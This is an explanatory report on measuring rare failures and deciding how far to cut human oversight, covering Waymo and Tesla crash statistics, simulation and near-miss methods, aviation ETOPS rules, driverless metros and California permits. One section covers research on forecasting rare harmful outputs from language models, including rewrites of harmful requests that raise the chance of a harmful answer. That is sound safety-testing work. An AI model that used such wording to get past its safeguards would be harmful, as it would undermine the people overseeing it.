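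For failures caused by events such as power cuts or earthquakes, years of operation in each city are a better measure than miles. Three thousand cars on a calm day cover a great distance but are exposed to only one day's weather and one state of the power grid. A year in one city without a harmful city-wide failure shows only that such failures average fewer than three a year. Showing that they happen less than once in ten years would take 30 years without one in a single city, or three such years in each of ten cities with unrelated weather and power supplies, however many cars were driving.

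### Stopping when the results look good

A company can also pass the 275-million-mile test by repeating it until it succeeds. Suppose its cars have the same death rate as human drivers, and after each death it announces a fix that makes no difference and starts counting again. Each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching 275 million miles without a death, so on average the company passes after 19 deaths and 1.7 billion miles. A regulator that looked only at the final run would see no deaths.

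Checking too often causes a milder version of this problem. If an analyst tests at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist rises to about 14%, or about 19% with ten checks.

The remedy is to fix the stopping rule in advance. The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests in the 1940s that allow for continual checking. One such test compares the human death rate, $H$, with half that rate. After $n$ miles and $k$ deaths, the evidence favours the lower rate by a factor of

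$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k e^{Hn/2}.$$

If the fleet is as deadly as human drivers, the chance that this factor ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how often anyone checks it. With no deaths, the factor reaches 20 after 550 million miles, and each death adds 127 million miles. The 550 million miles is twice the distance in the rule of three, but the test can continue after a death without starting again.

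### What Waymo's record settles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same counties, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It publishes its crash and mileage data so others can repeat the analysis.

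The published percentages and differences imply the following counts. The ranges are 95% confidence ranges that treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Crash outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
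| Death alone | not published | not published | not published | not published |

Chance cannot explain the results in the first three rows. If Waymo's cars were involved in serious-injury crashes as often as human drivers are, the probability of three or fewer such crashes would be far below one in a billion.

The choice of benchmark doesn't explain them either. The injury benchmark assumes that police never hear about 32% of human injury crashes, and corrects for this. Without the correction, human drivers would have about 696 crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%. The correction has a larger effect on the number of people spared. Waymo announced in September that at least 841 people had avoided injury, but without the correction the difference is about 513 crashes, so 841 is an estimate and not a minimum.

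The serious-injury result has become much stronger in six months. Waymo's figures to December 2025 imply three such crashes, compared with 38 expected from human drivers. Six months and about 100 million miles later, the expected number had risen to 58 and Waymo's count was still three. Some of this improvement may be due to delayed reporting, because Waymo relies on police reports for this category and marks a case as unknown until it has one. But even if ten unknown cases turned out to be serious, Waymo's count would be 78% below the expected number.

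Results for single cities and types of crash are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the 8.6 million miles its cars drove there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none. For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the difference between the 9 recorded and the 13 expected is not statistically significant.

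Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in deaths between its cars and human drivers, and it does not report deaths separately. At the national rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark here because it includes motorways and country roads. Waymo has published its benchmarks for deaths in advance and plans to make the comparison once it has enough miles, which makes it harder to choose a flattering method or moment later.

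Peer-reviewed work by Waymo's researchers supports the injury results. Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. An earlier peer-reviewed study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims.

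In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, added an outside comparison of Waymo with human drivers. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The overall result is convincing, since Waymo's rate implies about 64 crashes over that distance, where human drivers would have had about 203. But Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as an exception, which fits Zhao and colleagues' warning about applying a record from one place to another. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objected that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through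 than data on human drivers.

Remote staff were available for all of these miles, and Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it could expand safely. The record is therefore strong evidence that the cars and their staff together injure fewer people than human drivers, and it supports running the service without a safety driver. It cannot show how safe the cars would be with half as many remote agents, because nobody has published a comparison of periods with different staffing.

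### How the comparison group decides the result

More mileage would not resolve the dispute over Tesla's crash statistics. Tesla says that cars using its Full Self-Driving system are at least ten times safer than the average American vehicle, which is older and has fewer safety features, according to The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026). In May 2026, Reuters found several invalid comparisons behind the claim. Tesla had also given its figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Stan's *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (2026).

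In June, Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the US road-safety regulator to examine the statistics, calling the underlying analysis "weak and misleading" (Kirkham, 2026, *US senators ask for review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data*).

An invented example shows how much the comparison group can matter. Suppose cars using a driver-assistance system have 10 serious crashes per 100 million miles:

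| Comparison group | Serious crashes per 100 million miles | Apparent advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| All cars on all roads | 100 | 10 times safer |
| Cars of the same age on all roads | 50 | 5 times safer |
| Cars of the same age on the same kinds of road | 20 | 2 times safer |
| The same model on the same roads, with the system off | 12 | 1.2 times safer |

After 10 billion miles, the cars using the system would have had about 1,000 serious crashes, enough to estimate their crash rate to within about 6%. But the system's apparent advantage would still vary more than eightfold depending on the comparison group. The comparison in the last row is the fairest, but drivers may use the system mostly in easy traffic, so even that comparison could make the system look safer than it is.

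The same check barely changes Waymo's results. A later study with Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human-driven vehicles overall, and 90% fewer than for those from model years 2018 to 2021. Location matters much more. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a company that drove in Phoenix but compared itself with San Francisco drivers could appear more than three times as safe as it is. For this reason, Waymo advises against using a national average.

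How safe a fleet looks can also depend on whether the benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. The United States had about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts every crash involving one of its cars should compare itself with the crashed-vehicle rate. Using the crash rate would make a fleet of average safety look about 70% worse than average.

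The distance required also depends on whether a self-driving car is compared with all human drivers or only with sober ones. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal crashes. Removing those crashes, and ignoring the small share of miles that drunk drivers cover, lowers the human rate from 1.09 to about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance a self-driving car must cover without a death to match that rate rises from 275 million to about 466 million miles. The average driver is the right comparison for predicting what happens if robotaxis replace typical journeys, but the sober driver is the better one for someone choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a careful friend.

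Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system, so Tesla's crash figures for it reflect the driver's work as well as the software's, as do those for a test car with a safety driver. Even a perfectly matched comparison therefore could not show that the driver can safely stop watching.

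## Can rare failures be measured without waiting for them?

Measuring a death rate by counting deaths takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving because almost all of those miles are uneventful. Engineers can instead use a simulator to stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur on the road, then correct the estimated failure rate for the difference. They can also extrapolate from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Developers of language models can measure how likely each of a few hundred prompts is to produce a failure, then use those probabilities to forecast failures over many thousands of prompts.

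### Making danger common in simulation

Suppose another driver swerves into an automated car's lane just ahead of it on one trip in 100,000, and the car crashes in 10% of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then one per million trips. A plain simulation of 10,000 trips would probably miss the problem, because it has a 90% chance of containing no such swerve.

Importance sampling changes how often each situation comes up. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the simulator, and let $I(x)$ be 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it does not. After $n$ simulated trips, the estimated crash rate is

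$$\hat P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,I(x_i).$$

If the simulator stages a swerve on half of the trips, swerves are 50,000 times as common as in reality, so each resulting crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. Simulating 10,000 trips would produce about 5,000 swerves and 500 crashes. The estimate is 500/50,000 divided by 10,000, or one crash per million trips, with a 95% range of about 0.91 to 1.09 crashes per million. A plain simulation would need more than 500 million trips to be that precise.

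### When a danger never comes up

The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the simulator leaves something out. Suppose that, also on one trip in 100,000, a child on a scooter rolls out from behind a parked van, and the car hits the child in 40% of these cases. The true rate is then five crashes per million trips. A simulator that never includes the scooter still gives an estimate of one crash per million, with the same narrow range, and simulating more trips only narrows the range around that wrong number.

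One safeguard is to draw some trips, say a tenth, from ordinary simulated traffic. If the model of ordinary traffic includes the scooter, the scooter can then appear, and no weight can exceed 10. But it appears on only one simulated trip in a million. In 99.6% of runs of 10,000 trips, the car hits no child and the estimate stays near one per million. In the other 0.4%, a single collision raises the estimate to about 1,000 per million. The average over many runs is correct, but every run is far from the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

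### Traffic that challenges the car

A realistic trip involves thousands of decisions by other drivers, and the weight of the whole trip is the product of the ratios for each decision. If a simulator altered 1,000 decisions and each ratio were 0.9, the weight would be about $10^{-46}$, and the estimate would depend on a few very unusual trips. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simulator that alters only a few decisions. The other vehicles drive normally almost all the time and manoeuvre dangerously only at selected moments, which greatly reduces the test miles needed without biasing the result.

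Feng's group extended this in a 2023 paper in Nature by training the other vehicles with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. According to Michigan Engineering (2023), the group trained the software only on safety-critical data because most moments in traffic are safe and contain no information about crashes. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster, and they also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles. The speed-up measures how many miles the method saves compared with testing in ordinary traffic. It does not measure how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones.

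A current version of the method, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, picks its challenger at each moment as follows:

1. For every nearby vehicle, the simulator lists the possible manoeuvres and how likely a human driver would be to make each one.
2. It multiplies each likelihood by the estimated chance that the manoeuvre would cause a crash, with a typical human driver standing in for the automated car.
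3. The vehicle with the highest total becomes the challenger and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more often. All the others drive normally.

Using a human driver as a stand-in for the automated car is a weak point, because the car may fail where a human would not. The paper cites a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If a moment looks harmless for a human driver, the simulator does not change the traffic, so the car's failures there appear no more often than in ordinary driving.

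The second part of *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* tests Autoware, an open-source driving system, and estimates that it crashes once every 332 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. In the tests, the software also stopped unexpectedly at some roundabouts, a fault its developers fixed. But at that crash rate, 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated traffic would contain about 100 crashes, so Autoware is an easy case. The result does not show that the method would work for a car that crashes less often than people do.

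The simulated human drivers had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers in Michigan. The researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers overlook a nearby vehicle so that the crashes would match real statistics, so the agreement shows that the adjustment worked. It doesn't show whether the simulated drivers react realistically to an automated car, which also affects replays of takeovers.

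### From near misses to crashes

Near misses can be measured without a simulator. A common measure is time to collision, the time until two road users would collide if both kept their current speed and direction. A car that is 10 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. For crossing paths, post-encroachment time is the time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. A crash corresponds to zero on both measures.

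Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, provides a way to extrapolate to zero. Hydrologists use it to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record. The main result is that, beyond a sufficiently extreme threshold, the tails of most common distributions take nearly the same mathematical form. If the threshold is a time to collision of one second, and $y$ is how far an encounter falls below it, the share of near misses that go at least that far is approximately

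$$S(y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ determines how quickly severe cases become rarer, and the shape $\xi$ determines how likely the most extreme cases are. If $\xi$ is negative, severity has an upper limit; if positive, extreme cases remain fairly common; and if zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. A crash is an encounter with $y=1$.

Suppose a fleet has 400 near misses in a million miles, and the best fit has a shape of 0 and a scale of 0.15 seconds. The predicted rate is $400\times e^{-1/0.15}$, or about 0.5 crashes per million miles. With only 400 near misses, however, the data cannot reliably distinguish between these three curves:

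| Shape | Scale (seconds) | Predicted crashes per million miles |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.1 | 0.165 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.150 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 1.6 |

The predictions differ by a factor of about 40, although the curves look almost identical over the range of the data. If the fleet had no crashes in the same million miles, the rule of three would give an upper limit of three crashes per million miles. Including the near misses lowers this limit to roughly 1.6 and also provides a best estimate, which is useful but not a substitute for hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

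Even this gain depends on near misses and crashes having the same causes. Suppose most of a fleet's near misses occur when a car brakes late behind a slower one, while its worst crashes occur when a car fails to detect a cyclist. Late braking produces a smooth range of close calls that may well extend to a crash. A car that fails to detect a cyclist doesn't brake, so a curve fitted mostly to late-braking near misses can't show how often the fleet's cars will hit cyclists.

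Near misses and crashes followed very different patterns in Autoware's scripted tests. When another vehicle travelling in the same direction strayed into its lane, Autoware kept the least cautious class of safety margin in 51% of tests as the vehicles approached, yet it never crashed. When it had to respond to a left-turning vehicle, it crashed in 56% of tests, and none of the remaining tests fell into the least cautious class. Near misses alone would therefore have pointed to the wrong situation as the more dangerous one. These were deliberately difficult tests of a weak system, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but they show why one curve should not be used for every kind of encounter.

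A company can check the assumption by predicting crashes of each type from near misses and comparing the predictions with the crashes that happen. Waymo's cars have been in 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed, enough for a meaningful comparison. If the method predicted those crashes poorly, there would be no reason to trust its predictions of deaths.

### Forecasting what a language model will do at scale

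A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times may comply on the next attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. This works like a near-miss measure, since a prompt with a probability of 1% is closer to producing the behaviour than one at one in a billion, even if neither has produced it yet.

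Their method measures this probability for each prompt in a test set, takes the ten highest values and fits a curve from extreme value theory. If $Q(n)$ is the probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, the curve is

$$-\ln Q(n)=Kn^{-c},$$

where the data determine $K$ and $c$. Suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.0006%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.012%. The left-hand side falls from 12 to 9, a reduction of a quarter, and the curve assumes that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase. The most dangerous prompt in 100,000 would then have a probability of about 0.6%, and the most dangerous in a million about 2%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would almost certainly have found nothing.

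Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten most dangerous, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

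The average error across all sizes was a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method therefore usually gives a useful idea of the order of magnitude, but is occasionally very far off. It did better in a smaller trial that sampled full answers, and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether at least one prompt would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

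All these tests drew the small and large sets of prompts from the same source, and the large set was at most about 1,000 times the size of the small one. Real users change what they ask, and some look for wording that gets past the safeguards. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording matters by having another model rewrite each of 309 harmful requests 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite.

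Angell and colleagues also used a random 30% of the rewritten requests to forecast the worst cases among the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. But the same model rewrote all the requests, so this does not show that the forecasts would hold for users who phrase their requests differently.

### Estimating a tiny probability directly

Jones and colleagues extrapolate to a larger number of prompts. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) instead estimates the chance that an input drawn at random from a fixed distribution makes a model produce a particular word or word fragment. The models always produce their most likely output, so only the input is random. Wu and Hilton ran each very small model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method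 could run the model only about 65,000 times.

One group of methods used importance sampling, searching for inputs that trigger the output and weighting them by $p(x)/q(x)$. Another tried to estimate the probability without finding any such input. It split the model's internal state on each of $n$ inputs into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part to get $n^2$ artificial states. This turns 65,000 inputs into about 4.3 billion artificial states, but the method assumes that the two parts vary independently.

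Importance sampling was more accurate, but the comparison included a correction fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without that correction and found that importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest outputs as exactly zero. The paper also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one internal state in ten reaches the first step, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on for six steps, the event's probability is one in a million.

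This method was generally the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the method that combined internal states did better, because its errors tended to be overestimates. Someone deciding whether to remove a human check may reasonably prefer overestimates.

Other work from 2026 studies complete answers to a fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues created an unsafe version of a model by shifting its internal activity towards harmful answers, then sampled from that version and weighted the results. They matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) instead sample from the original model and repeatedly concentrate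 on the partly written answers that seem most likely to end in failure.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) estimates how often a model that was further trained to write secure code still writes insecure code. The researchers reversed the change that this training had made to the model's word probabilities, which made insecure code common enough to count. They then estimated how quickly its frequency changed with the size of the reversal, and extrapolated back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting, including some for failures that occurred only a few times in 100,000 attempts.

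They also applied importance sampling to the same samples. On one task, the altered model's samples included none of the insecure programs that the trained model wrote. Importance sampling gave an estimate 77 times too low, and its 95% range didn't come close to the true rate. On another task, a single rare program made the estimate 11 times too high. Extrapolation was within about 30% in both cases, but it did worse on the same tasks for versions of the model from other stages of training. On the first task, extrapolation was five times too high, while importance sampling was within about a third. On the second, extrapolation was eight times too low and importance sampling was 24 times too low. The researchers could tell which method to trust only by comparing the samples with failures they had already counted directly. All these results are for one fairly small model and short pieces of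 code.

### How much model error a claim can bear

These methods all replace most of the exposure with a model, whether of traffic, of the tail of a curve or of future prompts. More computing reduces the sampling error but not the model's error. Suppose a simulator estimates a fleet's death rate at one per billion miles, with a 95% range of 0.9 to 1.1. The American rate for human drivers is about 11. The fleet would still be safer than human drivers if the simulator's estimate were ten times too low, but it would no longer be ten times safer if the true rate were more than about 10% above the estimate.

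Engineers can measure part of this error by comparing the simulator's predictions of minor crashes with the hundreds that a large fleet actually has. It is much harder to put an upper limit on the risk from a cause of death that nobody has put in the simulator. If such a cause had killed no one in Waymo's 271 million miles, the upper limit from the rule of three would still be about 11 deaths per billion miles, as many as human drivers cause in total over that distance. Lowering that limit requires more driving or a proof that the cause cannot arise.

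## What evidence have transport regulators accepted for reducing human oversight?

Transport regulators have often had to decide whether a machine could operate with fewer people, or with a smaller safety margin, before anyone had enough experience to rule out rare disasters. In aviation, they measured the rate of a fairly common failure and used it to calculate the rate of a rare one. On some metros, they accepted a mathematical proof because the operator could keep people and objects off the track. For self-driving cars, California requires a modest amount of driving and a long written safety argument.

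### Twin-engine airliners over the ocean

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, so the danger over an ocean is that the second engine fails before the plane reaches an airport. American rules kept these planes within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at their speed on one engine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then relaxed the limit to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) recounts this history and allows some flights to go further. These changes did not remove pilots from the cockpit, but they are the clearest precedent for reducing a safety margin based on fleet records.

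The records show how many engines shut down in flight. Under the FAA's *Appendix K*, which contains the current limits, the worldwide fleet of a given aircraft-engine combination normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA will assess it. The fleet's shutdown rate over the latest 12 months then determines how far from an airport the aircraft may fly.

A simple model shows why the rate matters so much. If each engine shuts down $\lambda$ times per hour, a twin-engine plane has a first shutdown $2\lambda$ times per hour. The other engine must then run alone for up to $T$ hours, and it fails in that time with a probability of about $\lambda T$. The rate of losing both engines is therefore at most about

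$$2\lambda^2 T$$

per flight hour, if the engines fail independently.

| Longest flight to an airport | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Flight hours per double shutdown in the simple model |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 100 million |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 420 million |
| 240 minutes | 0.01 | 1.25 billion |

When the FAA let planes fly up to 180 minutes from an airport instead of 120, it required the engine shutdown rate to fall from 0.05 to 0.02. A rate of about 0.041 would have kept the calculated risk constant. At 0.02, the calculated risk fell by three quarters despite the longer flying time.

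Nobody could have shown this by counting double shutdowns, because by the rule of three, supporting a limit of one in 420 million flight hours would take about 1.25 billion flight hours without one. The 250,000 engine-hours in the rule are only 125,000 flight hours, a ten-thousandth of that, but they are enough to estimate roughly how often single engines shut down. Five shutdowns in that time are exactly 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours, with a 95% range of 0.006 to 0.047. A fleet that just passes could therefore have a true rate more than twice the limit, so there is good reason to keep counting shutdowns after approval.

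The FAA still counts shutdowns, but it also looks at their causes. A plane with a shutdown rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can get approval for 120-minute routes only if the manufacturer lists fixes that would bring the rate down to 0.02. Under the guidance in force before 2007, an airline normally needed a year's experience with the plane before flying 120-minute routes, and another year on those routes before moving to 180-minute ones.

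### When one cause stops both engines

The calculation fails if one cause can stop both engines. In 1983 a twin-engine airliner landed in North America without engine power because it had taken on too little fuel. In August 2001 another landed without power on an island in the eastern Atlantic after a fuel leak the crew had not understood. The FAA considered both safe landings extremely lucky. Its 2007 rule requires new designs to warn the crew of a fuel shortage while enough remains to reach an airport. It also restricts maintenance on both engines at once, since a mechanic may make the same mistake on both.

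Cargo fires are also a hazard. They happen about once in 10 million flight hours, roughly 40 times as often as double engine shutdowns in the model for 180-minute approval. A plane approved for 180 minutes therefore needs a fire-suppression system that lasts 195 minutes, to allow for a delay at the airport.

Planes with three or four engines had largely been exempt from these rules because they had spare engines. But even good engine records could not have revealed the risk of running out of fuel after a loss of cabin pressure. Boeing calculated that if a four-engine airliner with ordinary fuel reserves lost cabin pressure between about 7 and 12.5 hours into a 16-hour flight, it would have to descend to 10,000 feet, where it would not have enough fuel to reach either end of its route.

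### What the FAA does when the rate rises

A small airline can exceed a limit on engine shutdowns by bad luck. The FAA gives the example of ten twin-engine planes that together run for 73,000 engine-hours a year. A single shutdown puts their rate at 0.014 per 1,000 engine-hours, above a limit of 0.01, and keeps it there for 12 months. If the true rate were 0.005, half the limit, the airline would have about a 31% chance of at least one shutdown in a year. An equally reliable fleet of 100 planes could have seven shutdowns in a year and stay within the limit, and would exceed it in about 3% of years.

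When an airline has a high rate of engine shutdowns, the FAA asks for the cause of each one and the remedy, rather than withdrawing the airline's approval because of the rate alone. If the shutdowns share a cause or point to a wider problem at the airline, the FAA can shorten the permitted distance from an airport or revoke the approval until the airline has fixed the problem. This gives pilots less reason to keep a doubtful engine running to protect the statistics. Disengagement counts, by contrast, gave test drivers more reason to leave the automated system engaged.

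Another route to approval, introduced with the Boeing 777, doesn't require the usual service record. The manufacturer has to show that the new design avoids the faults of its earlier ones, then test the engines and fly long diversions with one engine off. A mixed method requires at least 15,000 engine-hours of service. At a rate of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, a fleet would average only 0.3 shutdowns in that time, so the approval depends almost entirely on engineering analysis and tests. The FAA monitors the fleet's service record after approval.

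Extended flights by twin-engine airliners grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Engine shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, half of what the FAA had thought possible. The agency attributes much of this drop to the design and maintenance rules, which is plausible because a manufacturer that wanted access to longer routes had to find and fix the causes of shutdowns.

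### One pilot in the cockpit

Reducing the number of pilots is harder to justify with this kind of evidence. Under one proposal, two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would fly while the other rested. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on the idea and concluded in 2025 that nobody had sufficiently shown it to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The concerns included illness, fatigue, the grogginess of a pilot who has just woken up, and the loss of a colleague who checks each action.

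Autopilots already do most of the flying during the cruise, and serious accidents are rare, but that record comes from flights with two pilots. Suppose one pilot overlooks one serious problem in 100, and the second catches 90% of those. Together they miss one in 1,000. Removing the second pilot would make misses ten times as common. No one could have predicted this increase from the accident record, because it doesn't include the problems the second pilot caught.

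Waiting for accidents is no better, because they are so rare. If two-pilot flights had one fatal accident during the cruise per 10 million flights, it would take 30 million lone-pilot flights without such an accident to show with 95% confidence that the new arrangement was no worse. Researchers can measure how often pilots fall ill and, in a simulator, how quickly a resting pilot can take over. Those figures could support a calculation like the one for engines, but a reliable count of the mistakes that a second pilot prevents is still lacking. Airlines would have to collect that count while both pilots were still on duty.

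### Metros without drivers

Paris opened metro line 14 in 1998 with driverless trains. Engineers used the B method, a form of formal verification, to develop the software that keeps the trains apart and controls their emergency brakes. They described mathematically what the software had to do, turned this description into code in small steps, and proved that each step preserved the required properties. They completed nearly 28,000 proofs for about 86,000 lines of code. The developers reported finding no errors in that code during later tests.

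A new line had no service record, so the proof mattered much more than it could for a car. The proof still depended on assumptions about brakes, sensors and the track, but a railway operator can enforce many of them. The operator chooses the trains and maintains their brakes. Tunnels and platform doors keep most people and objects off the track, and no other driver can cut in ahead. Mobileye's rule for following distance, by contrast, depends on how hard an unknown driver might brake.

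A metro train that loses contact with the control system can stop. This may leave passengers stuck in a tunnel, but it is usually far safer than carrying on. An airliner over the Atlantic cannot stop, and a robotaxi that stops may block an ambulance.

Line 14 opened without drivers, but line 1, the oldest in Paris, had to be converted. Its operator introduced driverless trains in 2011 and completed the change the following year, after adding platform doors to the existing stations. Staff in a control centre still supervise the trains, deal with breakdowns and talk to passengers. The proof removed the need for a person at the front of each train, but it did not show how many people the control centre needs.

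### California's mileage stages

Self-driving cars lack the closed track of a metro and the long record of data on engine shutdowns that airliners have. Since April 2026, California has required companies to test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to run a driverless commercial service. Each stage requires 50,000 test miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Smaller totals apply when a company wants to extend an existing permit, for example to a new area.

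The last column gives the 95% limit on the rate of any kind of event that does not occur during those miles:

| Application | Miles required | Limit after a clean record |
|---|---:|---:|
| New permit, low-speed vehicle | 10,000 | one per 3,300 miles |
| New permit, car | 50,000 | one per 16,700 miles |
| New permit, heavy vehicle | 500,000 | one per 167,000 miles |
| Extended permit, car | 25,000 | one per 8,300 miles |
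| Extended permit, heavy vehicle | 250,000 | one per 83,000 miles |

On the streets Waymo uses, human drivers would have an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles, so a car that completed 50,000 miles without one could still be almost 16 times as dangerous as a human driver. Waymo's fleet now covers 50,000 miles in about two hours. A car exactly ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have a 15% chance of completing that distance without an injury crash.

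The mileage must also be spread across the intended operating conditions. If a company divided it equally among ten combinations of road, weather and time of day, each would get 5,000 miles. Even with no events, that would support an upper limit of only one event per 1,700 miles for each combination.

The 50,000-mile figure comes from the testing data of companies that had already obtained driverless permits, not from a target crash rate, according to the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*. The 500,000-mile figure for heavy vehicles reflects how far companies had tested them in other places, as well as their longer routes and higher speeds. Because the figures are based on what earlier applicants did, they give little indication of how much driving would demonstrate safety. The department says it will not rely on mileage alone and will judge each application as a whole.

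Driving 50,000 miles is quite useful for catching common problems. A car that got stuck every 1,000 miles would get stuck about 50 times, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third. If it contacted remote staff every five miles, it would make 10,000 contacts. The company could use the record of those contacts to plan staffing, but the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* does not require that record in an application.

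At each stage, heavy vehicles can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles outside California if the conditions are comparable. The California DMV compares road type, speeds, lane use, climate and signs. Counting miles driven elsewhere is a sensible way to avoid pointless repetition, but Zhao and colleagues' calculations show that even a small doubt about whether two places are alike can make a large difference.

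The final decision depends on the department's judgement. To grant a commercial permit, it must be satisfied that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk" of death or injury, a phrase the rules do not define, according to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog. The blog also reported in 2026 that the California Teamsters union had promised legal action against the rules and that leading state and federal politicians had promised to overturn them.

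### Rules at the UN and in Britain

The UN's Regulation 157, approved in 2020, lets drivers on motorways stop watching the road while an automated system keeps the car in its lane. It first applied only up to 60 km/h, but a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. The driver must still take over when alerted, and the car must stop itself if the driver does not. Approval involves examining the manufacturer's safety documents and testing the car on a track and on public roads.

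In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a broader text on automated driving that also covers vehicles that need no driver. It combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, physical tests and reporting from vehicles in service. It sets no mileage requirement equivalent to California's 50,000 miles.

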